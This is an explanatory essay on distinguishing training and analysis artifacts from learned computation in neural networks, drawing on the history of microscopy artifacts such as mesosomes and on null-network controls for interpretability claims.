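# Telling training artifacts from learned computation inside neural networks

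## What an interpreter sees in a network, and what could have put it there

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers design the network's architecture and how it learns, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. An interpreter looks for recognizable structure in the trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one kind of input, a direction along which activity varies with some property, a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a step), or a coordinate whose values are far larger than all the others.

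A structure that an interpreter finds in a network may be a learned computation, which exists because it helps with the task and which the network uses for that purpose. It may instead be a training artifact, which is really present in the network but owes its form to the training procedure, meaning everything about how engineers trained the network apart from the task itself. If they had trained the network another way, the artifact would be different or absent. An analysis artifact comes from the interpreter's own tool and would turn up even in a network that had learned nothing. Microscopists faced the same difficulty with mesosomes, which looked like organs of the bacterial cell but came from the preparation of the specimen.

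### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights. The weights start at random values, called the initialization. A number called the seed determines these values and the run's other random choices, such as the order of the examples. In training, the network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong its outputs are. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that came next. The gradient, computed with calculus, measures for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

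The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. With $\theta$ for the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the step size, its basic form is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

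$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. The second line first corrects for both averages starting at zero, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about $\alpha$, because it divides each gradient by its typical size.

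Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the axes in which the weights are written. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). SGD steps directly against it, while Adam's first step is equally long in both coordinates and so runs along the (1, 1) diagonal. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD takes the same step as before, but Adam now steps directly against the gradient too. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* extends the point to a whole training run. If we rotate the parameters before training and undo the rotation afterward, SGD produces the same model it would have produced without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

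### What flows through a transformer, and the tools for looking at it

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are the whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks that the model handles as single units. The context window is the longest stretch of tokens the model processes at once in training.

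For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this stream starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, or an MLP layer, which passes each token separately through a bank of neurons. The model predicts the next token from the final value of the stream.

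In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture gives single neurons a special role. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) therefore treats MLP activations as having a privileged basis, a coordinate system whose individual axes carry more structure than random directions do. The residual stream should not have one, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains. Layers read and write the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into the matrices without changing the function the network computes, though LayerNorm, a common normalization step, depends slightly on the axes. When extreme values nonetheless gather at a few coordinates of the stream, called outlier dimensions, something must have picked out those axes.

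Three tools recur in the literature. The first is the probe, a simple classifier that an interpreter trains to read a property off the network's activations. A linear probe computes $w^\top z + b$ from an activation vector $z$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for running probes on live models, names the residual stream as the standard place to attach them. It also repeats an old warning that a probe may learn the property from its labelled examples instead of finding it in the network.

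A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with a wide middle layer, trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. The interpreter then inspects the directions one by one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that both steps lose information. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary also depends on the text used to fit it. SAEs fitted to ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs fitted to chat transcripts had one.

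The third tool is ablation, in which the experimenter removes or replaces part of the network's activity and observes the effect on the output. In a variant called patching, the replacement comes from a run on a different input.

### Five possible sources of a structure

When an interpreter finds something with one of these tools, the tool itself is one possible source of it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits have all yielded plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

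Architecture can also affect the structure an interpreter sees. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes networks trained to draw one picture, a skull from the image-breeding experiment Picbreeder. In a 12-layer network, visualizations of the intermediate layers showed the picture being composed from meaningful parts. Networks with 11 or 13 layers did not show this organization. The comparison covers a single image and relies on visual inspection, but it suggests that adding or removing one layer can matter.

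Structure can also come from the data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the syntactic complexity of the training text determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. The task is another source of structure, and the standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A small transformer trained on it learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this strategy only after reverse-engineering the network.

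The remaining possible source is the training procedure. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) usefully distinguishes the data and task, which determine what a network should learn, from the initialization, optimizer and batch size, which bias it toward some adequate solutions over others. A language model's task is to predict its data, so data and task are hard to separate, and a test of the training procedure has to hold both fixed.

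Each part of the procedure could leave its own kind of mark:

- The optimizer can favour particular axes, as Adam's weight-by-weight scaling does.
- Initialization can survive in the finished network when the weights never travel far from their starting values, a condition that theorists call the lazy regime.
- A tokenizer that cuts a surname into three pieces creates a need for machinery to join them, machinery that would have no purpose if the surname were one token.
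- A short context window hides every longer dependency from the network, so a structure that fades out at the window's length may reflect the window and not the language. Gradient truncation, which cuts off the backward pass of a recurrent network after a fixed number of steps, can have a similar effect.
- Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, and a network may look sparser than its task requires because weights that contribute little have drifted towards zero.
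- Dropout switches off random units during training, which rewards keeping the same information in several places.
- Numerical precision could push large and small quantities into separate coordinates, since computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different size.

The last of these, precision, had been seriously proposed as the cause of the outlier dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues tested it. They rotated the residual stream of a trained model with 200 million parameters, which barely changed its loss of about 3.02. They also trained new models with random rotations built in, and these learned as well as the original. They judged that precision was not the main cause and suspected the Adam optimizer instead.

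### When a structure depends on the training procedure

To test such suspicions, we can say that a structure depends on the training procedure if it changes when an experimenter changes one training choice and keeps the task, the data and the final loss equal. The loss must be equal because a network that has learned more will also look different inside. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, by measuring effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations occupy. In the language model GPT-2, effective rank averaged 11.12 under Adam and 16.00 under Muon. This gap would count as dependence on the optimizer if the two models had equal loss, but otherwise it could also arise because one model had learned more.

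Well-known comparisons fall short of the definition because they vary more than one choice at once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network evolved in Picbreeder with one trained with SGD to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but information about a single concept was scattered in disconnected pieces inside the SGD network, while in the evolved network it largely was not. Evolution also had no fixed target picture and grew the architecture as it went, so the difference cannot be attributed to SGD alone, and Kumar and colleagues warn against doing so.

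Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one after another. They started from the same weights with each of three optimizers, which were SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which takes account of how weights affect one another. The network trained with Shampoo ended with the lowest effective rank. It also forgot less of the earlier versions and so scored better at the end, which means the networks' losses were not equal.

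An experiment on the order of training fits the definition most closely. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small image networks from the same weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then trained on an identical sequence of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu compared the networks' internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 for perfect agreement, and measured their difference as 1 minus the average CKA over two layers. The 16 matched pairs still had an average difference of 0.139, and the two networks in a pair classified about 3% of images differently. In five pairs whose shared training continued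 for 50,000 steps, the difference was 0.190.

The networks were tiny, and equal accuracy is only a stand-in for equal loss. Even so, the result shows that networks can perform equally well and still differ internally. They were alike in at least one respect. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations, with 500 examples per digit, the classifiers reached practically the same accuracy for both training histories.

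Whether a structure counts as changed also depends on the similarity measure. CKA ignores rotations, so it would miss a change in which axes are special, which is what matters for a privileged basis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes more generally that no single measure of similarity exists. It also reviews evidence that large models trained from different seeds, and sometimes with different widths or architectures, tend to learn similar representations, though these could still differ in detail. A structure that persists under a new seed may still change under a new optimizer, so an experiment can show independence only from the training choices it varied.

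### The level of the claim

A neuron's role in detecting indirect objects can be a training artifact even when the network's algorithm for finding them is not. Biderman and colleagues discuss a study that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, while the particular neurons involved fluctuated considerably. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level because it describes an implementation detail. By the working definition, the neuron's role depends on the training procedure, but the algorithm does not, so far as anyone has checked.

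Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work that found a similar split in SAEs. Individual features differed between independently trained SAEs, but the subspaces they covered were reproducible. They recommend treating the choice of what to analyze, whether a neuron, feature, circuit or something larger, as a hypothesis to test.

However, Biderman and colleagues also point to settings where the high-level mechanisms themselves vary widely between runs, which affects how the models behave in unusual cases. The low-level claim is still useful, because someone who wants to edit or monitor one particular model needs to know which neuron does the job in that model, even if it got there by accident.

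### Origin and use

Where a structure came from is one question, and whether the network uses it is another. All four combinations of answers occur.

| Origin | Does the network use it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | The Fourier strategy for modular addition, described by Sharkey and colleagues |
| Task | No | Object counts that a probe can read in the last layer of an image model, where changing them no longer alters the answer |
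| Training procedure | Yes | The layer that holds the attention heads most responsible for telling word senses apart, which varies with the seed, according to Biderman and colleagues |
| Training procedure | No | Neurons that respond to a single output class, a leftover of early training that does not help the finished network, also from Biderman and colleagues |

The object counts come from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image transformers trained to count. The middle layers showed the reverse pattern. Patching the tokens there flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Researchers using only probes would have picked the wrong layer as the one that affects the answer, while patching alone would have found the right layer without showing what its tokens carried.

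The word "represents" causes much confusion because it covers claims of very different strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, arranges these claims on a scale. At the weak end, the claim is that a probe can extract a signal correlated with the property, on data like the data it was fitted to. At the strong end, the claim is that editing the signal steers the model, and only this kind of evidence bears on whether the model uses the signal.

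Even the results of interventions can be misread. After an ablation, later components can partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues note, and the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. Ablating a part that the network normally relies on may therefore have only a small effect. A large effect shows that the part matters but not what it does. To determine that, an experimenter has to state the operation that the part supposedly performs and predict which later quantities the intervention should change and which should stay the same.

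## How microscopists learned to recognize preparation artifacts

A microscopist usually has to kill a cell to see its inside in fine detail. In the traditional method, a chemical called a fixative hardens the cell by coagulating its proteins or linking them together. The microscopist then replaces the cell's water with alcohol, embeds the cell in wax or resin, cuts it into thin slices and stains them. Any of these steps can produce an artifact, a structure that the living cell did not have. Biologists argued for most of a century over which structures in their pictures were artifacts, and interpreters of neural networks now use versions of the tests those biologists devised.

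### A blank made of egg white

In the 1890s many biologists believed that protoplasm, the living substance of cells, was a network of fine threads, because they saw one in stained slices. The English physiologist William Bate Hardy suspected that the fixatives had created it. In *On the Structure of Cell Protoplasm* (1899), he treated egg white and gelatine the same way as cells. Chemists call a sample like this a blank. It lacks the thing they are looking for, so any signal it gives must come from the procedure.

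When Hardy fixed an egg white solution with mercuric chloride, it turned into a spongy network of fine bars, which he saw in slices no more than a micron thick. The solution contained 13 grams of solids per 100 cubic centimetres. The gaps between the bars did not stain and held only fluid, and by hand he could squeeze out fluid equal to about 60% of the gel's volume. Solutions with 30 and 60 grams of solids gave meshes of other sizes. At 60 grams, the gaps were so small that he could not tell whether they still connected, and he warned that a microscope pushed to that limit mainly magnifies "the personal equation of the observer".

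In gelatine, the choice of fixative changed the type of structure as well as its size. At 7 to 15 grams of gelatine per 100 cubic centimetres, alcohol or sublimate produced a solid containing closed bubbles about 7 microns across. An excess of formalin, left to act for 16 hours, turned the same gelatine into an open net. Alcohol or sublimate produced an open net only below 5 grams per 100 cubic centimetres. Someone who had only the finished slices could have described the same material as having two different structures.

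Alfred Fischer, a German botanist working in parallel, precipitated protein solutions with the common fixatives and obtained granules and threads much like those other researchers had described in cells. He even produced them inside dead, empty plant cells that he had soaked in a protein solution.

Blanks also weakened arguments about what a structure was for. G. L. Gulland had claimed that the granules in certain white blood cells could not be secretions because they sat at the nodes of the network, and secretions ought to lie in the gaps. Hardy replied that the secretory granules of the frog's pancreas also sit at the nodes, while those of the orbital gland lie on the net or in the gaps depending on the fixative. He had also stirred grains of carmine pigment into egg white before fixing it. Where the grains were numerous enough, every node of the net had one, so inert particles could also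 take up the position that Gulland had treated as a clue to function.

Hardy's nets show that fixatives can produce a network in material that has none, but not that protoplasm itself has none. In the same year Wilson, in *The Structure of Protoplasm*, compared fixed slices of sea urchin, starfish and brittle star eggs with living eggs of the same kinds. In the living eggs he saw tiny spheres packed into a clear substance, with much smaller granules scattered between them. He could tell the spheres from the larger granules without a stain in the brittle star *Ophiura*, because in life its spheres are olive or pinkish brown and its larger granules are lemon yellow. In the fixed slices the spheres stayed colourless while the material between them took up dye, which made a mesh stand out. Wilson concluded that the mesh was an emulsion seen in cross-section, and that good fixation preserved the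 visible structure very nearly as it was in life.

Wilson and Hardy could both be right. When a blank reproduces a pattern, the pattern's appearance is no longer evidence that the structure is real, so other evidence is needed. Wilson had other evidence because he could look at a living egg. A network with random weights is the same kind of blank for interpretability research. If an analysis finds a pattern there too, finding it in the trained network isn't evidence that the network learned it, but the network may still have done so.

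### The same bacteria, fixed and unfixed

Bacteria are too small for a light microscope to resolve their insides, and an electron microscope needs a vacuum, which rules out living specimens. So George Chapman and James Hillier could not use Wilson's check when they saw dense bodies beside the growing cross-wall of a dividing bacterium in 1953. Philip Fitz-James named these bodies mesosomes in 1960. They looked like bags of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane.

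Microbiologists soon credited mesosomes with energy production, DNA replication, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and the formation of spores. Higgins and Daneo-Moore, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), noted that most of these proposals rested on where mesosomes lay and how many appeared in cells doing specialized work. Mesosomes also fit a popular theory, proposed by François Jacob and colleagues in 1963, that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell's envelope, whose growth pulls the two copies apart. Mesosomes often touched the DNA in micrographs, and Antoinette Ryter developed a model in which a mesosome anchored the DNA and split in two as the copies separated.

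Nanne Nanninga, a microscopist in Amsterdam, studied the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracture. This technique involves freezing cells, breaking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface, and it can be done without a chemical fixative. His 1968 paper, *Structural Features of Mesosomes*, still described mesosomes and the texture of their envelope. For a second study, published in 1971, he froze some cells directly and treated others with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing them. He scanned several hundred cells from each group and found mesosomes readily only in the fixed ones. He had frozen and fractured both groups, so those steps could not explain the difference.

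Nanninga thought the result could mean either that fixation creates mesosomes or that living cells contain mesosomes that become visible only after a fixative stabilizes them. The comparison could not show which was true, because it tested only whether mesosomes were visible without osmium, and a real structure can be hard to see without fixation. Bacteria certainly have DNA, for example, but the nucleoid, the region that holds it, is distinct in fixed cells and hard to make out in unfixed, growing ones.

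Nanninga wrote cautiously that "some care is needed in drawing conclusions" about mesosomes from fixed material. In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023), he admits that this softened his real opinion. He had met disbelief and sometimes open hostility when he presented the findings at conferences.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore took up the question in another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They counted mesosomes in at least 50 fractured cells for most treatments:

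| Treatment before freezing | Fractured cells that showed mesosomes |
|---|---|
| Unfixed, kept at 37 °C | 2% |
| Unfixed, poured over ice | 6% |
| Unfixed, with 20% glycerol at 37 °C | 27% |
| Unfixed, poured over ice, with 20% glycerol | 50% |
| Fixed with glutaraldehyde | 72% |
| Fixed with osmium tetroxide | 65% |

The osmium figure comes from the cleanest fractures, but osmium-fixed cells seldom broke well, and most experiments with them gave only 8 to 14%. Overall, mesosomes were about 92% rarer in unfixed cells than in fixed ones, which agrees with Nanninga. But chilling the cells and adding glycerol made most of the mesosomes reappear.

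Higgins and Daneo-Moore also tested Nanninga's suggestion that the fixative upsets membrane metabolism and the dying cell grows mesosomes. Using radioactive labels, they found that both fixatives stopped the cells from making DNA, RNA, protein and new membrane lipids too quickly for such growth to occur. They concluded that living cells do contain mesosomes, but that these are hard to see because an unfixed cell usually breaks across a mesosome rather than along its surface.

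The experiments were careful, but their conclusion was wrong. They had ruled out growth but not direct damage to the membrane by the fixative, which later experiments found. Chilling and glycerol are also treatments, so finding mesosomes in cells that had received them did not establish that untreated cells had any.

By the mid-1980s, better freezing methods had persuaded most microbiologists that mesosomes are artifacts. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Jacques Dubochet and colleagues froze bacteria so that the water inside formed a glass instead of ice crystals, then cut them into sections and viewed them without fixation, drying or staining. They confirmed that the structures are artifacts, which appear in large numbers during osmium fixation. This evidence was stronger than the fracture experiments for two reasons. First, a cut section does not depend on where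 a cell happens to break, so Higgins and Daneo-Moore's explanation no longer applied. Second, the method could show membranes well. It resolved detail down to about 3 nanometres and revealed a bilayer 5.5 nanometres wide under the wall of *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a bag of folded membrane should have been visible if one were there.

Researchers still use this kind of crossed comparison. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021), a study of membrane formations induced by part of an enzyme, reports convoluted membranes after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. It proposes that fixation draws water out of a compartment while the membrane around it keeps its length, which forces the membrane to fold. An explanation like this strengthens the case that a structure is an artifact, because it accounts for the structure's shape as well as when it appears.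 Retraining a network with a different optimizer is the closest equivalent interpretability researchers have to preparing a sample a second way.

### Damage that follows the knife

Frozen sections have their own artifacts. Dubochet and colleagues describe the damage from cutting as severe, but they could recognize it and allow for it because it always bears a fixed relation to the direction of the cut. Bacteria lie at all angles in a frozen block, and the knife crosses them all in one direction, so if every cell looks squashed along the same line, the knife caused the squashing.

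This test works without an undamaged specimen for comparison. It requires only that some detail of the procedure vary independently of the specimen and that a feature change with that detail. For a neural network, the detail might be the length of the context window. If a structure always ends where the window ends, in models trained with different window lengths, the window probably determines how far the structure extends.

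A later step can remove the clue, however. *Electron beam-induced changes in vitreous sections of biological samples* (Sartori Blanc, Studer and colleagues, 1998) examined frozen sections of maize, cartilage and human red blood cells. Cutting had compressed the sections along the knife's path. A moderate dose of electrons from the microscope's beam then altered them again, so that the most conspicuous cutting marks largely disappeared and the organelles became easier to see.

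The fact that a structure changes with the cell's condition is a much less reliable guide to whether it is real. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found that when they blocked protein synthesis with an antibiotic, the average area of mesosome membrane in a glutaraldehyde-fixed section nearly doubled. They took this as evidence that mesosomes were real, since a physiological change could regulate them.

A fixation artifact, like a real structure, can depend on the state of the cell. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) describes *B. subtilis* grown for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, a compound made by a bacterium that lives in an insect. Electron micrographs showed frequent mesosome-like structures in the treated cells and no conspicuous ones in the controls. The paper attributes mesosomes to fixatives but still treats their abundance as a sign that diaphorin had altered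 the membranes. A weakened membrane presumably folds more easily during fixation. Similarly, a direction in a network that grows stronger when the task changes may still owe its form to the optimizer.

### Agreement between instruments

The philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening* gave the best-known argument for trusting a structure that two instruments reveal. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which works by different physics, shows the same arrangement of bodies in the same platelets. Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes produced identical patterns that were both artifacts.

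Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that even if the two microscopes have nothing in common, the platelets under them came from blood that someone had collected, stored and prepared. Dense bodies could have formed during those steps, and both microscopes would then have recorded them faithfully. Hacking's argument rules out only artifacts of the microscopes. It also doesn't show what the bodies are, which Hacking himself said was a job for biochemistry.

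The mesosome became the test case in a dispute over how far to trust agreement between independent methods. Philosophers call a result robust when independent methods yield it. In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness had failed as a criterion, because microscopists had interpreted specimens prepared in a variety of ways as evidence for mesosomes for 15 years before deciding they were artifacts. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that a fuller reading of the literature supports the opposite conclusion, because the data against mesosomes were more robust in the end and microscopists were right to rely on them.

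Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected Culp's account and doubted that robustness matters much. He argued that microscopists used what he calls reliable process reasoning, trusting a picture only as far as they trusted the process that produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, Hudson thinks that microscopists would never have believed in mesosomes if they had relied on robustness. The same entry reports Marcel Weber's simpler view that this was only an ordinary causal experiment, which showed that fixatives caused mesosomes. Jacob Stegenga raises the practical difficulty for Culp that evidence from different methods often conflicts, as it did here, and nobody has a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust.

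The counts by Higgins and Daneo-Moore show the problem with the early agreement. After glutaraldehyde fixation, mesosomes appeared in 78% of thin slices and 72% of freeze fractures. After osmium, the figures were 66 to 68% for slices and 65% for the best fractures. In unfixed cells, the average was 5.3%. Slicing embedded cells and fracturing frozen ones are very different operations, so their agreement to within a few percentage points in fixed cells was good evidence that neither had produced the mesosomes. But it couldn't show whether the fixative had produced them, because all those cells had been fixed.

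This supports a narrower version of Hacking's argument than either side in the dispute defended. Agreement between two methods is evidence only against errors they do not share. The number of methods that agree matters less than whether any of them leaves out the suspected step. Hudson is right that finding that step requires examining the process. But Nederbragt fairly objects that microscopists re-examined their methods only after they had some reason to doubt mesosomes, so re-examination cannot have started the doubt.

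Nederbragt's example shows how to choose a second method. To learn whether bacteria can enter cells from a cow's udder, researchers put the two together in a dish, killed the bacteria outside the cells with an antibiotic, broke the cells open and counted the survivors. As positive and negative controls, they ran one strain known to invade cells and another known not to. But some bacteria might still have survived outside the cells if the cells locally produced an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic. Repeating the experiment with another antibiotic would do little to remove this doubt, because it relies on the same principle. An electron micrograph of bacteria inside a cell would help much more, because it doesn't depend on an antibiotic killing the bacteria outside.

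Biochemistry never gave mesosomes this kind of independent support. Researchers can separate nuclei and mitochondria from broken cells in a centrifuge and measure their characteristic enzymes. Nobody managed to isolate mesosomes this way, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore acknowledged in 1974 that no known enzyme or chemical marker was unique to them. Nederbragt thinks the mesosome was rejected as a real structure because neither freezing nor biochemistry supported it, and that it would have been rejected less easily with support from either one.

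### The Golgi apparatus and Einstein from noise

Biologists have also mistaken a real structure for an artifact. In 1898 Camillo Golgi, using a silver-based stain, saw a dark network inside nerve cells. The stain gave inconsistent results, and for half a century many biologists held that the network was a deposit of metal or a product of fixation. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued that fatty material in the cell could form layered figures like it during preparation. Electron micrographs in the 1950s then showed stacks of flattened membrane sacs where Golgi had seen his network. This structure, now called the Golgi apparatus, processes and sorts proteins on their way out of the cell.

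Palade and Claude in effect relied on a blank. They had good evidence that preparation could produce a lookalike of the Golgi apparatus, and they wrongly inferred that it had produced the Golgi apparatus itself. The Golgi apparatus was a real structure that only some preparations made visible, which fits the second of Nanninga's readings, the one that turned out to be false for mesosomes. With a light microscope and the evidence available in 1949, the two cases would have been hard to tell apart.

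An artifact can also arise after imaging. Cryo-electron microscopists work out the shape of a protein from thousands of very noisy pictures of single molecules. A program shifts and turns each picture until it best matches a reference image, then averages them to cancel the noise. In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues ran such a procedure on 1,000 pictures of pure noise, with a photograph of Albert Einstein as the reference, and the average was a recognizable portrait of Einstein.

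A small calculation shows why. Let the reference image $t$ have length 1 as a vector of $d$ pixel values, and let every pixel of the noise have a standard deviation of 1. At any one position, the match between a noise picture and $t$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the program tries many positions and keeps the best. If it tries 1,000 positions, and we treat them as independent, the best match averages about 3.24. The mean of $N$ aligned pictures is then roughly

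$$\bar{n} \approx 3.24\,t + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \approx \sqrt{d/N}$$

where $r$ is leftover noise. With 10,000 pixels and 1,000 pictures, $r$ has a length of about 3.2, so the portrait and the remaining noise are equally strong. With 100,000 pictures the noise falls to about 0.3 while the portrait stays as it was. Collecting more data makes the false image sharper.

Splitting the pictures into two halves and checking that the averages agree does not help if both halves use the same reference, because both averages will then show Einstein. The agreement comes from the shared step, as it did with mesosomes. Starting from a different reference is a better test, since an image that comes from the data should still appear. In 2013 Richard Henderson invoked "Einstein from noise" when he disputed a published structure of an HIV envelope protein, arguing that the pictures used to build it gave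 no convincing sign of containing the protein. Someone who searches thousands of neurons for the best matches to an expected pattern, and then averages them, likewise risks producing that pattern from noise.

### Where the analogy fails

Osmium fixative acts on a bacterium that already exists. The cell either had mesosomes before fixation or did not, so microscopists could get closer to the answer by disturbing it less, and Dubochet and colleagues could leave out the fixative. Researchers can't leave out training, because it creates the network's learned computation from random weights that contain none. Replacing Adam with SGD only substitutes one training procedure for another, and neither resulting network is an undisturbed original.

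The word "artifact" therefore changes its meaning between the two fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes experimental artifacts as data that misrepresent their object. A mesosome in a micrograph is an artifact in this sense, because it misrepresents the living cell. An analysis artifact in a neural network, such as a feature that an SAE would produce even if the weights were random, is also an artifact in this sense. The blank and the lesson of "Einstein from noise" apply to analysis artifacts almost unchanged.

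A training artifact is a real property of the network, not a misrepresentation of it. If one coordinate of the residual stream has enormous values because of the optimizer, an accurate measurement will find them. Similarly, a tree on a windy coast grows with a lean, and an accurate photograph shows the lean. The wind caused it, but the tree's roots and branches have grown to suit it.

For this reason, calling a structure an artifact has different consequences in a neural network. Once microbiologists had traced mesosomes to the fixative, they could remove them from the list of organelles and stop asking what the living bacterium used them for. A researcher who traces a structure in a network to the optimizer still has to test whether the network uses it, because later layers trained alongside that structure and may have come to depend on it.

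The practical difficulties also differ. Nanninga could compare hundreds of cells because a mesosome is recognizable in any of them. Two networks trained separately may have no neurons that correspond one to one, so the interpreter must first decide what would count as the same structure in both. But an interpreter can apply any number of tools to the same weights without altering them, whereas a microscopist who has fixed a cell can no longer examine it unfixed. Checking for analysis artifacts therefore takes fairly little work, while checking for training artifacts by experiment usually requires training another network.

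## Run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing

A null network has the same architecture as the network under study but lacks the computation that the researcher claims to have found. Its weights are usually random. It serves as a control, as egg white did for Hardy.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A common type of analysis at the time marked parts of the fish's brain as predictive of the emotional scenes. The analysis tested a great many small volumes of the brain separately, without the stricter threshold needed when running many tests, some of which will succeed by chance even on pure noise.

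*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar exercise with BERT, a 2018 language model, with its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

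Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but it does not explain the probe's accuracy. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a sentence's average activation depends on which words it contains. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews, and so beat guessing even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of probes on other random networks, rather than with guessing, exposes this.

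### How to run the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a number that summarizes the finding, such as a probe's accuracy or the average interpretability score of an SAE's features.
2. Build several null networks from different seeds.
3. Run the whole analysis on each of them with the same settings. Fit a new probe or train a new SAE each time, and repeat every search and selection.
4. Compare the original network's number with those of the null networks.

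Repeating the search matters because the best of many random scores can be high. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) took up to 175 concepts, each defined by 50 words, and looked for the coordinate of a language model whose sign best separated each concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation. But when they repeated the search with random sets of 50 words, the best coordinate scored 0.63 to 0.65 at the 95th percentile, depending on the model. The real concepts therefore had to beat that score, and they averaged 0.85 to 0.88. They used random words instead of random networks, but the same reasoning applies to random networks.

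*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a probability by drawing random cases. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the original network's score, $B$ the number of null networks and $T_b$ the score of null network $b$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the null networks that score at least as high as the original. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 84% accuracy, and the interpreter builds 20 random networks. If one of them also reaches 84%, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. If none does, it is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest value that 20 null networks allow, because the smallest attainable p-value is always $1/(B+1)$. With 100 null networks it is about 0.0099.

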